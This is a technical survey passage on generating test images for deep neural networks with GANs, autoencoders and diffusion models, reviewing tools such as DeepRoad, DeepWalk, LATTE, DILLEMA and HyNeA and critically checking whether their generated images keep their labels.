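It would be hard to collect pairs of photographs that show the same scene with and without snow. DeepRoad therefore uses UNIT, a method from *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (2017) that needs only a pile of dry scenes and a separate pile of snowy ones. Each kind of scene has its own encoder, generator and discriminator. UNIT assumes that a dry and a snowy picture of the same place have the same code. To encourage this, the two encoders share the weights of their last few layers and the two generators share those of their first few, as *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018)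 explains. If E₁ encodes dry scenes and G₂ draws snowy ones, the snowy version of a dry scene x is

T(x) = G₂(E₁(x)).

Training reduces three errors at once. The first is the difference between an image and its reconstruction by its own encoder and generator. The second is high when the snow discriminator classifies the generated snowy images as fake. The third is the difference between a dry scene and the same scene translated to snowy and back. Reducing the third error discourages UNIT from losing the layout of the road, but it can't rule this out, because a translation that bent the road and then straightened it on the way back would also have a low error.

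Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from one of hard rain. The dry scenes came from two Udacity recordings with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. The team tested three networks from the Udacity competition: Chauffeur, which *DeepTest* also used; Autumn, a CNN that works on the apparent motion between frames; and Rwightman, whose design is not public. The table shows the number of violations for four values of ε, the largest difference allowed between the steering angles before and after translation.

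| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the competition, so accuracy in good weather was a poor predictor of consistency in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it makes little use of earlier frames.

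The figures for rain suggest another explanation. Autumn has the same number of violations at every tolerance, so all 5,279 exceed 40 degrees, a very large error on a highway. DeepRoad translates each frame separately, so the rain may change abruptly between frames and disrupt the motion signal that Autumn relies on. The sequence would then be unrealistic even if each frame looked right.

Zhang and colleagues judged the images by comparing examples with real footage. Yuan and colleagues later ran the released DeepRoad model and found that it damaged some scenes when it changed the weather, so the correct steering angle did not always stay the same.

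UNIT also produces only one snowy version of each dry scene. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) removes this limit by splitting the code into content, which both kinds of scene share, and style, which is specific to each kind. A tester could keep the content and vary the style to get light snow, deep snow or snow at dusk, if the training images include them.

### DeepWalk and its proof

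Yuan and colleagues' tool, DeepWalk, can change anything in an image that a GAN has learned to vary. The title of their paper describes these changes as "provably valid".

They start from the common hypothesis that the images of one class lie on a thin, continuous surface in the space of all possible pixel values, called a manifold, and that different classes have separate manifolds. A GAN with one continuous latent space for all classes must then also assign codes to the gaps between manifolds, and those codes give meaningless images. If the generator covers all K classes, the valid share α of its images satisfies

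α ≤ exp(−(D/2L) · √(2 ln K)).

D is the smallest distance between two manifolds, and L limits how fast the image can change as the code changes. With D/2L = 1, at most 12% of the images can be valid for 10 classes and about 2% for 1,000. With D/2L = 0.1, the limits are 81% and 69%. Yuan and colleagues argue that D is large for a varied collection such as ImageNet, but they don't measure it, so the formula alone doesn't show that the valid share is tiny. Their experiment is more persuasive, because two earlier tools with a single latent space produced only meaningless blocks of colour on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

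DeepWalk avoids the problem by giving the generator a class label along with the code, so that it draws from one manifold at a time. The upper bound for K = 1 is 100%, but that doesn't guarantee that any image is valid.

The search then works as follows:

1. Find the codes of the source images by GAN inversion and put them in a queue. For each code, calculate its sensitivity, which is how strongly the image reacts to small changes in the code. Record the highest value.
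2. Either take a code from the queue and move it in directions that have worked before, or pick a random new point on the manifold. The share of guided moves starts at zero and rises to 80% as the search succeeds.
3. Discard the new code if its sensitivity exceeds the recorded maximum.
4. Draw the image. If it improves the chosen goal, such as neuron coverage, add its code to the queue and update the preferred directions.

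The theorem concerns the third step. Suppose the tester removes the most sensitive fraction τ of the images, and invalid images that were among them make up a fraction p of the whole set. The valid share then changes from α to

α′ = (α − τ + p) / (1 − τ).

This is an improvement whenever p > τ(1 − α), that is, when invalid images are more common among the sensitive ones than in the whole set. For example, if 900 of 1,000 images are valid and the tester removes 10, of which 5 are invalid, the valid share rises from 90% to 895/990, or 90.4%.

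The proof assumes that the generator's inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, that L is finite and that the class manifolds don't touch. It takes the link between sensitivity and invalid images from earlier work on GANs. Even if these assumptions hold, the result applies to the share of valid images, not to any particular image. An image also counts as valid if it lies on any of the manifolds, so an image of a dog that had turned into a convincing cat would still count. The gain is small in practice because DeepWalk removed less than 1% of its images, so a valid share of 90% could rise to 91% at most. Otherwise, validity depends on how well the GAN has learned each class.

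Yuan and colleagues tested five CNN designs, each with one version for CIFAR-10 and another for 100 classes of ImageNet. Each tool ran for four hours on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. With neuron coverage as the goal, DeepWalk found 19,679 errors in ResNet50 on ImageNet. DeepHunter, which changes pixels and applies simple geometric changes, found 7,455, and DeepTest found 614. When DeepWalk moved at random instead of in its preferred directions, it found 7,337 errors, about as many as DeepHunter, so its advantage in that comparison came from the guidance rather than from the learned images alone.

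Yuan and colleagues considered it impractical to check so many images by hand, so they used statistical measures of image quality, on which DeepWalk scored best. Retraining gives some indirect evidence that most labels were right. Retraining ResNet50 on 7,000 of DeepWalk's images with their assumed labels raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.15% to 80.75%, whereas *DeepTest*'s images lowered it to 72.16%.

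In road scenes, DeepWalk also changes the direction of the road, so a relation that requires the same steering angle no longer applies. Yuan and colleagues instead used differential testing, comparing the outputs of three steering networks. DeepWalk's images produced 15,547 disagreements, compared with 2,375 for DeepRoad's rain images and 2,213 for its snow images.

### DETECT: one feature at a time

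DeepWalk changes several features of an image together, so a failure doesn't show which one caused it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that changes a single feature.

DETECT uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that first converts the random code into separate lists of numbers for the layers that draw the image. Each number is called a channel. The model in these experiments has 9,088 channels, many of which each mainly control one visible property, such as glasses, eyebrows or skin colour. Channels in early layers tend to affect shape and pose, while those in late layers tend to affect texture and lighting.

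A feature is relevant to a task if changing it can change the correct label, and irrelevant if it never does. An irrelevant feature is spurious if changing it nevertheless has a strong effect on the network:

|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ.

Here F is the network's raw score for the class, and x and x′ differ only in that feature. In the main experiment, τ is 40% of the original score. This metamorphic relation is stricter than requiring the labels to match, because a large drop in confidence counts as a violation even if the label stays the same.

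DETECT applies it in five steps:

1. Draw an image from a random code and record the network's score.
2. Use gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affects the score, and keep the most influential ones in each layer.
3. Shift each of these channels by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower the score, and keep the shifts that lower it by more than 40%.
4. Show the images before and after the shift to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and ask whether the relevant feature has changed.
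5. Report the channel as spurious if it hasn't. If it has, search for the smallest shift that changes the network's label, and ask the model what the correct label now is.

In one experiment, two networks had to tell whether a person in a portrait wears glasses. Their accuracy on ordinary test portraits was almost the same, at 99.70% for ResNet50, a CNN, and 99.17% for SWAG ViT, a vision transformer. But 65% of the influential channels in the CNN were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% in the transformer. The CNN also reacted to eyebrow height and clothing, and the transformer to face width and lighting. Chen and colleagues suspect that the transformer relied more on irrelevant features because they trained only its final layers on faces. The experiment can't confirm this, since the two networks also differ in design.

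DETECT's developers also compared it with Mimicry, a 2025 tool from an overlapping group of researchers that mixes the StyleGAN codes of different classes until the label changes. On the glasses task, DETECT averaged 1.3 seconds per run and Mimicry 96.8, and DETECT's images stayed much closer to their sources. The 1.3 seconds probably leave out the time needed to choose the channels, which was about 5.8 seconds in a separate experiment, so the speed advantage may be overstated. With a car detector, Mimicry came closer to the point where the output changes, but for dog breeds there was no clear difference on that measure.

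Unlike the other tests in this section, DETECT starts from generated images. It shows how a network reacts to changes in invented faces, and a tester would have to add GAN inversion to test an existing photograph. The features are also not perfectly separate, so a shift that mainly moves the eyebrows may slightly alter the shading around the glasses.

### LATTE: moving towards other classes

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, again start from real source images. Their tool, LATTE, searches for failures between classes, where networks tend to be less certain. It uses a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that builds its codes from a fixed list of entries, here 512.

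To test a network on a handwritten 4, LATTE encodes the image and picks an image from another class, such as a 9, as the anchor. It divides the line between the two codes into ten equal steps and moves E steps along it:

z′ = z_source + (E/10) · (z_anchor − z_source).

The default is E = 3, or 30% of the way. LATTE then replaces each part of z′ with the nearest entry from the list, so that the decoder can handle the code, and decodes the result. Each anchor gives a different direction, so one source image can produce thousands of follow-up images. LATTE doesn't need the network's weights or repeated queries to refine an image. It counts any change of label between the source image and the follow-up image as a failure.

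Duan and colleagues used 100 correctly classified source images per network and compared LATTE with Mimicry and SINVAD, a tool from 2020 that searches the latent space of a VAE. The table shows average failures over ten runs for three of the six networks.

| Dataset | Network | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
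| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE found at least one failure for every source image, Mimicry for 98% or 99%, and SINVAD for 29% to 44%. For ResNet50, LATTE took 51 seconds, SINVAD 72 and Mimicry 198, excluding the time to train the image generators. The paper doesn't make clear whether each failure count comes from 10,000 images in total or 10,000 per source image. This doesn't affect the ranking, but 2,875 failures would be 29% of the images in the first case and only 0.3% in the second.

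LATTE uses one latent space for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its published examples are recognisable pictures. This suggests that a shared latent space is more usable than Yuan and colleagues' experiments implied. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns random codes, because LATTE starts from the code of a real image and changes it by a limited amount.

### Does the move change the correct label?

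When LATTE changes a 4 towards a 9, the image may at some point really be a 9, or a shape that nobody could name. A change in the network's label would then be correct. Mimicry and SINVAD have the same problem.

Duan and colleagues respond by measuring how far the follow-up image has drifted from its source. They pass both images through DINOv2, a separate network that summarises an image as a list of numbers φ(x), and calculate

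drift = 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A drift of zero means that the lists point in the same direction. LATTE's average was 0.112 on MNIST and 0.066 on ImageNet, compared with 0.159 and 0.114 for Mimicry. As E rose from 1 to 5, the number of failures levelled off at about 3 or 4 steps, but the drift kept growing and reached about 0.29 on MNIST. Beyond five steps, the images increasingly resembled the anchor. This is why they chose three.

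The analysis gives a sensible reason to stop at three steps and shows that LATTE doesn't get its extra failures by drifting further than its rivals, but it doesn't show that the labels are still correct. Closing the gap at the top of a 4 changes few pixels and may cause little drift, but it can turn the digit into a 9. Duan and colleagues don't establish how much drift normally accompanies a change of label, for example by measuring it between a real 4 and a real 9. They report no human check of the labels, and they are careful to describe the failures as signs of unstable decisions rather than definite errors.

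In another experiment, they ran pairs of networks on 10,000 LATTE images and counted disagreements. On SVHN, a set of house numbers, both networks were about 96% accurate on ordinary images but disagreed on 4,991 of the LATTE images. It seems unlikely that all of these were clear digits.

Encoding and decoding an image also changes it slightly, even when the code doesn't move. The reported results start at E = 1, so some failures may come from the autoencoder and not from the move towards the anchor. A run with E = 0 would show how many failures the autoencoder causes on its own.

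### Better images and the failures they reveal

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did ask people to check the labels. They studied truncation, a standard way to improve the images from a StyleGAN by pulling each code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged. Lower values give more typical images, which usually look better but vary less. A tester might also expect them to reveal fewer failures.

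The main method resembles Mimicry. It truncates the code of a generated image, mixes in the code of a rival class, and searches for the least mixing that changes the label the network assigns. An adaptive version lowers the truncation parameter ψ separately for each code until the image is acceptable. A simpler method uses only truncation, lowering ψ until the label changes. An automatic screen rejected follow-up images that differed too much from their sources. Two people then judged whether each remaining image was still a valid example of its original class.

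The table shows results for two small CNNs, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between the valid images.

| Dataset | Setting | Codes tried | Valid failures (of 25) | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No truncation | 504 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
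| MNIST | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | Truncation only | 499 | 19 | 0.156 | 3.8 |
| Fashion MNIST | No truncation | 431 | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| Fashion MNIST | Adaptive | 169 | 22 | 0.214 | 13.0 |
| Fashion MNIST | Truncation only | 93 | 25 | 0.227 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 275 | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.8 |
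| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.421 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Truncation only | 266 | 16 | 0.386 | 6.0 |

Without truncation, 14 of the 25 apparent failures on MNIST were not valid digits of the original class, even though all had passed the similarity screen. This casts doubt on any argument that relies on closeness to the source image, including LATTE's. LATTE's share of invalid images may well be lower, because it starts from real digits, whereas some of the generated source images were probably already malformed.

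On all three datasets, moderate truncation (ψ = 0.6) produced more failures per code that people accepted as valid, and roughly twice as many on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, these failures resembled each other more. With 25 images per setting, differences of three or four images could easily be due to chance.

No method was best on every dataset. The adaptive version had the highest yield on MNIST but gave almost no benefit on CIFAR-10, where a fixed ψ of 0.5 did best, producing 16 valid failures from 118 codes. Merabishvili and colleagues conclude in their abstract that code mixing finds faults at a higher rate than truncation alone, but on Fashion MNIST truncation alone had twice the yield of the best mixing method.

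## How do diffusion and language models generate test images?

DeepRoad needed a new collection of video frames for each kind of weather. Diffusion models remove most of that work because they come already trained on very large collections of captioned pictures. A tester can ask for dusk, snow or a red car in words, and some newer tools use a language model to write the request.

### From noise to a picture

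In training, a program mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the picture remains. A network ε_φ receives the noisy picture, the step number t and the caption c. Training adjusts its weights φ to reduce the average of

‖ε − ε_φ(x_t, t, c)‖²,

which is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate.

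Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, a_t is 0.25 and the noise at that pixel is −0.4. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.4, or about 0.05. If the network estimated the noise exactly, the program could recover 0.8. But when there is a lot of noise, many different pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and the best estimate is a blurred average of them. The program therefore removes only part of the estimated noise, runs the network again on the result, and repeats this for perhaps 30 steps. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise.

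The caption influences every step. The program estimates the noise with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_φ(x_t, t) + g · (ε_φ(x_t, t, c) − ε_φ(x_t, t)).

A higher guidance scale g makes pictures match the caption more closely but reduces their variety. Stable Diffusion, which many of the tools below use, does all this on an autoencoder's codes because they are much smaller than the pictures.

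### Is diffusion better than a GAN or an autoencoder?

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) put an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model into the same search program. They made 100 starting images with each generator and kept those that the tested CNN labelled correctly. The program then varied the numbers from which each image was generated until the CNN's label changed or 250 rounds had passed. For the diffusion model, these are the 16,384 numbers that make up the starting noise, and the prompt stays the same.

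Two people looked at each failing image and either chose its class or rejected it as invalid. The table shows results for the larger of two step sizes. "Label kept" counts the failures that both people accepted as valid and that still showed the original class.

| Task | Autoencoder: failures | Label kept | GAN: failures | Label kept | Diffusion: failures | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
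| MNIST | 99 | 36 | 96 | 42 | 87 | 12 |
| SVHN | 66 | 8 | 83 | 15 | 95 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 4 | 69 | 5 | 87 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 | 9 | 85 | 23 | 87 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 | 15 | 99 | 44 | 73 | 63 |

Almost every usable starting image eventually failed, so the failure counts mainly reflect how many starting images were usable. Human judgements distinguish the generators much better. Diffusion was the worst choice for digits and clearly the best for photographs. Maryam and colleagues report that it outperformed the GAN on CIFAR-10 by up to 32 times, but the ratio of their own counts, 37 to 5, is about seven. Step size also matters. With smaller steps on SVHN, diffusion produced 15 failures that kept the original label, against 7 for the autoencoder and 5 for the GAN.

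The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older generators, because they learned only from the tested network's training data, whereas Stable Diffusion had already learned from a far larger collection. For ImageNet, the team also fine-tuned one copy on teddy bears and another on pizzas. Some of the advantage may come from the training data rather than from diffusion. Stable Diffusion took almost two seconds per ImageNet picture, about a hundred times as long as the GAN.

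Only the autoencoder started from real test images. The GAN and the diffusion model generated their own starting images, so these experiments don't show how well diffusion can alter an existing photograph.

### Keeping the road where it was

A prompt such as "a snowy road" leaves open where the road runs, which is the one thing that a steering test must hold constant. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways of changing the scenery in images from a driving simulator without moving the road:

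- Instruction editing gives the model the image and a command, such as "change season to autumn". One setting controls how closely the result follows the command, and another how closely it follows the original image.
- Inpainting adds a mask that marks the road. The model repaints everything outside the mask and leaves the road's pixels alone.
- Inpainting with refinement then adds noise to the whole inpainted image and removes it again, so that the old road and the new scenery match better. An edge map of the original image guides this last step.

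An edge map is a line drawing that a simple program makes by marking sharp changes in brightness. A diffusion model can follow one with the help of ControlNet, a side network that starts as a copy of some of the model's own layers. In simplified form, each layer then computes

z_j = F_j(z_{j−1}) + γ · G_j(z_{j−1} + m),

where F_j is the original layer, G_j its copy and m the encoded map. The strength γ is zero at first, so the side network initially changes nothing. Training leaves F_j alone and adjusts the rest, using many examples of a picture with its caption and map. Other versions of ControlNet use depth maps, which record how far away each point is, or maps of object classes.

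An automatic check compared the shape of the road before and after editing, and rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under 1% from inpainting alone. People also rated the instruction-edited images as the least realistic, even though they saw only images that had passed the check.

Baresi and colleagues then ran four lane-keeping networks in the simulator, using a faster network to imitate each diffusion method. Cars left the lane or hit something 411 times with instruction editing, 97 times with inpainting and 92 times with refinement. Instruction editing, the least realistic method, produced more than two thirds of the 600 failures. The team suggests that its images' odd appearance may mislead the networks, and notes that these images were also furthest from the training data. Ranking the methods by failures alone would favor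 instruction editing, even though its failures are the hardest to interpret.

A drawback of the mask is that it also prevents the model from adding snow to the road, so the image may show a dry road through a snow-covered landscape.

In *AutoMT* (2025), language-model agents choose a metamorphic relation, which either adds something or replaces a condition. The tool adds an object by repainting only a masked region, but replaces the weather by editing the whole scene from an instruction. It then passes the edited image to a video model trained on driving footage. This avoids editing each frame separately, which may have disrupted DeepRoad's sequences.

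### DILLEMA on a foggy street

In all these methods, someone still has to decide which changes leave the correct output alone. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, give that decision to a language model. Their tool takes an image and a short description of the tested network's task. For a photograph of a street, it works as follows:

1. A captioning model, BLIP2, describes the image: "a gray car driving down a foggy street".
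2. A language model, LLaMA-2, reads the task and the caption and lists what may change. If the network must assign a class to every pixel, the road, cars and pedestrians have to stay, but the car's colour and the weather can change. If it only has to recognise the car, the surroundings can change too.
3. The language model proposes alternatives, such as red for gray and snowy for foggy.
4. It rewrites the caption as "a red car driving down a snowy street". It rewrites the whole sentence because swapping single words can cause contradictions. For example, replacing "tundra" with "desert" in a caption about a snowy road would put the snow in a desert.
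5. The program extracts an edge map from the original photograph. A diffusion model with ControlNet draws the new caption along those edges.

The language model thus sets Θ, the permitted changes, which people set by hand for brightness and rotation. It receives only the caption, not the photograph, so if the caption leaves out a distant pedestrian, only the edge map can preserve that person. The model's output also depends on how well the tester describes the task. For example, snow leaves the classes of most pixels unchanged, but a slippery road may need different steering, so Baresi and colleagues excluded rain and snow from their simulator study.

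For image classification, the team took 25 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made five versions of each image, for a total of 125,000 test images. The table shows how often three CNNs mislabeled them.

| Test images | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.26% | 2.55% | 1.47% |
| DILLEMA | 53.29% | 45.47% | 42.33% |

Baresi and colleagues conclude that DILLEMA's error rates are more than 15 times higher than those on the original test set. However, the original rates are surprisingly low. Yuan and colleagues' accuracy figure for ResNet50 on ImageNet implies an error rate of almost 24%, and DILLEMA's error rate is roughly double that. Baresi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

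Redrawing a photograph can cause errors on its own, as with LATTE's autoencoder. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, with no snow or other special condition in the prompt, and ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of the pictures. The DILLEMA team could have separated this effect from that of the red car or the snow by redrawing each photograph from its original caption.

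Chance also affected the results. All five versions failed for 33% of the source images, and none failed for 25%. For the remaining 42%, the result depended on which version the tool happened to generate.

### Were the images still correct?

In DILLEMA's human check, five people judged each image, and an answer counted if at least four agreed. In a random sample of 300 generated versions of ImageNet images, only one no longer matched its label. In a sample of 100 versions that ResNet18 misclassified, 82.7% were still valid. DILLEMA uses the 82.7% figure to adjust the average error rate down from 47.0% to 38.9%.

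These two results are hard to reconcile. If ResNet18 fails on 53% of all versions and 17% of those failures are invalid, then at least 9% of all versions must be invalid. A random sample of 300 should contain about 28 invalid images rather than 1. The team's use of two types of question may explain some of the gap. The lower figure is safer for counting failures.

The second dataset was SHIFT, a collection of synthetic driving scenes, from which the team made 10,000 test images for a segmentation network. The share of pixels that the network classified correctly fell from 97% to 38% for pavement, from 99% to 90% for roads, and from 97% to 87% for vehicles. The error rate for pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points.

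The large drops are the least certain. The human check found that roads and vehicles nearly always survived the redrawing, but pedestrians survived in only 11 of the 13 images with a clear verdict (84.6%). If the diffusion model has turned a pedestrian into a post, the network is right not to detect a pedestrian. The check didn't cover pavements. An edge map preserves the line of the kerb, but the surface beyond it could easily become grass or more road.

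### What does the 52.27% improvement measure?

Baresi and colleagues retrained ResNet18 on the original training images and the DILLEMA images. They report a 52.27% increase in accuracy on the DILLEMA images and a 20.19% improvement on the original test set.

Both figures are most plausibly relative reductions in the number of errors. The 20.19% can't be a gain in accuracy, because accuracy on the original test set was already 94.74%. As relative reductions, they would mean that the error rate fell from 53.29% to about 25.4% on the DILLEMA images, and from 5.26% to about 4.2% on the originals. The paper doesn't give the error rates after retraining, so this interpretation can't be checked against them.

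The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of DILLEMA images for the final test, so ResNet18's training data may have included the test images or other versions of the same photographs. The 52.27% is therefore weak evidence of better robustness, even to DILLEMA images.

On SHIFT, the team measured the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over the classes. Retraining raised this average overlap from 72.45% to 80.32% on the DILLEMA images and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the originals. These gains are more modest, and the one on the originals is the more useful result because DILLEMA didn't generate those images.

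### HyNeA: starting from the failure

DILLEMA requests a change and then finds out whether the network fails. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, start from the failure they want and adjust the diffusion model until it draws a picture that causes it. Their tool, HyNeA, uses a side network like ControlNet's but tunes it afresh for each test image:

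1. Draw a picture x from random noise. For ImageNet and driving scenes, check that the tested network recognises the intended class.
2. Copy layers of the diffusion model into the side network, with the connections set to zero.
3. Feed the tested network's own prediction into the side network, where ControlNet would use an edge map.
4. Draw the picture again as x′ and calculate the loss, L = ‖x′ − x‖ + CE(f(x′), k). The first term measures the difference in pixels. The second, the cross-entropy, is small when the tested network f gives a high probability to the chosen wrong class k.
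5. Follow the gradient of L back through the tested network and every denoising step, adjust the side network's weights, and repeat until the label changes.

Training ControlNet requires a curated dataset of pictures paired with maps. HyNeA doesn't require such pairs because it uses the tested network's output to check whether each adjustment helped. It does require access to that network's gradients, so it can't test a commercial service over the internet. It also requires a diffusion model already trained on the subject. For driving scenes, this was a model tuned on road images and guided by an ordinary ControlNet, so the method still depended on paired data collected earlier.

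HyNeA's source images are themselves generated. To test an existing photograph, a tester would first have to find starting noise that reproduces it.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, the StyleGAN tool from the last section, and with GIFTbench, their name for the diffusion generator in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. In the table, a structural similarity of 1 means that a failing picture has the same structure as its starting picture.

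| Task | Tool | Predictions changed | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (WideResNet-50) | HyNeA | 100% | 0.76 |
| ImageNet (WideResNet-50) | Mimicry | 82% | 0.21 |
| ImageNet (WideResNet-50) | GIFTbench | 100% | 0.56 |
| Face attributes (ResNet50) | HyNeA | 100% | 0.90 |
| Face attributes (ResNet50) | Mimicry | 1% | 0.49 |
| Face attributes (ResNet50) | GIFTbench | 47% | 0.76 |
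| Driving scenes (YOLOv8) | HyNeA | 100% | 0.74 |
| Driving scenes (YOLOv8) | GIFTbench | 72% | 0.61 |

HyNeA changed the predictions in every test and altered the pictures least. Mimicry had no suitable second class to mix in when the task was to change a single facial attribute.

But, as with LATTE, a changed prediction isn't always an error, because nothing in the loss keeps the true label the same. If HyNeA's target is "no glasses", it can succeed by removing the glasses, which makes the network's new answer correct. Weissl and colleagues describe HyNeA as making an attribute appear or disappear. They had people check only the ImageNet pictures, so the 100% for faces and driving scenes measures changed outputs, not confirmed failures.

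For ImageNet, 20 people judged whether the pictures still showed the original class. On average, they said yes for 79% of HyNeA's pictures, 46% of GIFTbench's and 29% of Mimicry's. They also rated HyNeA's as the most realistic. However, the GIFTbench figure comes from only four pictures, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. In Maryam and colleagues' much larger check, 109 of 160 failures (68%) that GIFTbench's generator produced for those two classes still showed the original class. The real gap between the two diffusion tools, HyNeA and GIFTbench, may be small.

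### What exactly changed?

When a tester asks a generative model to add snow to an image, the result looks realistic, but the tester doesn't choose how much snow falls, how dark the sky becomes or whether a parked car disappears. If the network under test then fails, any of these changes could be the cause. Adding 17 to every pixel value avoids this problem because the tester knows exactly what changed.

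Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, try to narrow down the cause. Their tool prompts an image editor to change one named feature and keep everything else the same. A vision-language model then compares the original and edited images and lists the differences it finds. One rule they tested was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The driving network broke this rule in 39.7% of the tests that turned the vehicle ahead green, 11.3% of those that turned it blue and 10.5% of those that turned it into a truck. The comparison also identified teal as a problem, although it wasn't on the list of colours to try.

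Broad edits caused more failures than narrow ones, but the causes were harder to identify. For example, another rule forbids steering left from the left-most lane, and the network broke it in about 90% of tests when SeFaR changed the whole background. It broke the rule in 29.1% of tests when only the lighting changed, 26.7% when only the traffic-light poles changed and 51.3% when both did. Several changes acting together therefore probably caused the 90% failure rate, and a developer couldn't tell from the broad edit alone which change to work on.

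Across the experiments, 16.3% of SeFaR's tests exposed a failure, though this average excludes several combinations of rule and feature in which the broad edit caused no failures. In automatic checks, 93.4% of the images still met the rule's condition, such as a vehicle being ahead. However, an edit can keep the vehicle in place but change the shadows or the road surface, and the vision-language model may not detect the change.

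The amount of change is easier to control than its content. Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for each combination of object class and condition, such as snow, and added them to the diffusion model's weights w with a strength s:

w* = w + s · w_snow.

As s rises, the same picture gradually fills with snow, and the tester can record the lowest value at which the network fails. The team switches the extra weights off during the early denoising steps because those steps largely determine the layout. Adding "in snow" to the prompt doesn't give the tester this gradual control, and it can rearrange the whole scene. However, each new class or condition needs its own training run, so the method again requires some of the preparation that text prompts had removed.

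## How can a tester tell that a generated image keeps its label?

A relation that requires the network to give the source image and the follow-up image the same label is valid only if both images have the same correct label. If a generator turns a 4 into a 9 or into unrecognizable noise, this condition fails, and a change in the network's output is a false alarm.

A few invalid images can cause a large share of the alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 follow-up images are invalid, and the network changes its label on 80% of these and on 10% of the valid ones. That makes 40 false alarms and 95 real failures, so 30% of the alarms are false although only 5% of the images are invalid. If retraining then cuts the failure rate on valid images to 2%, only 19 real failures remain alongside the 40 false alarms, and 68% of the alarms are false. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for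 Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, mention an earlier study of theirs that showed the same pattern, with failing images more likely to be invalid when the tested network was good than when it was poor.

### Limits on the change

The cheapest check is to limit the transformation in advance, as testers do when they set parameter ranges by hand. A range needs no work per image, and it applies to the transformation as a whole. Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh (2021), in *HOMRS*, point out that the usual alternatives judge one image at a time against a threshold, so they don't establish when a transformation as such has become invalid. (Their own answer uses the tested network's uncertainty.)

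But a range of permitted changes does not account for the individual image. Riccio and Tonella found that DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. They also note that some tools limit each change but not the total, so many small permitted changes can add up to an unrecognisable image.

A tester can instead limit the distance between the source and follow-up images, for example by capping the number of changed pixels or the largest change to any pixel. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) decided against such caps in *FuzzInsight* because the caps could exclude fog, motion blur and lighting changes.

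### PSNR and SSIM

Two standard measures of image quality give a softer limit. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error between the two images:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of pixel i before and after the change, N is the number of pixels, and 255 is the highest value in an 8-bit image. The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a smaller change.

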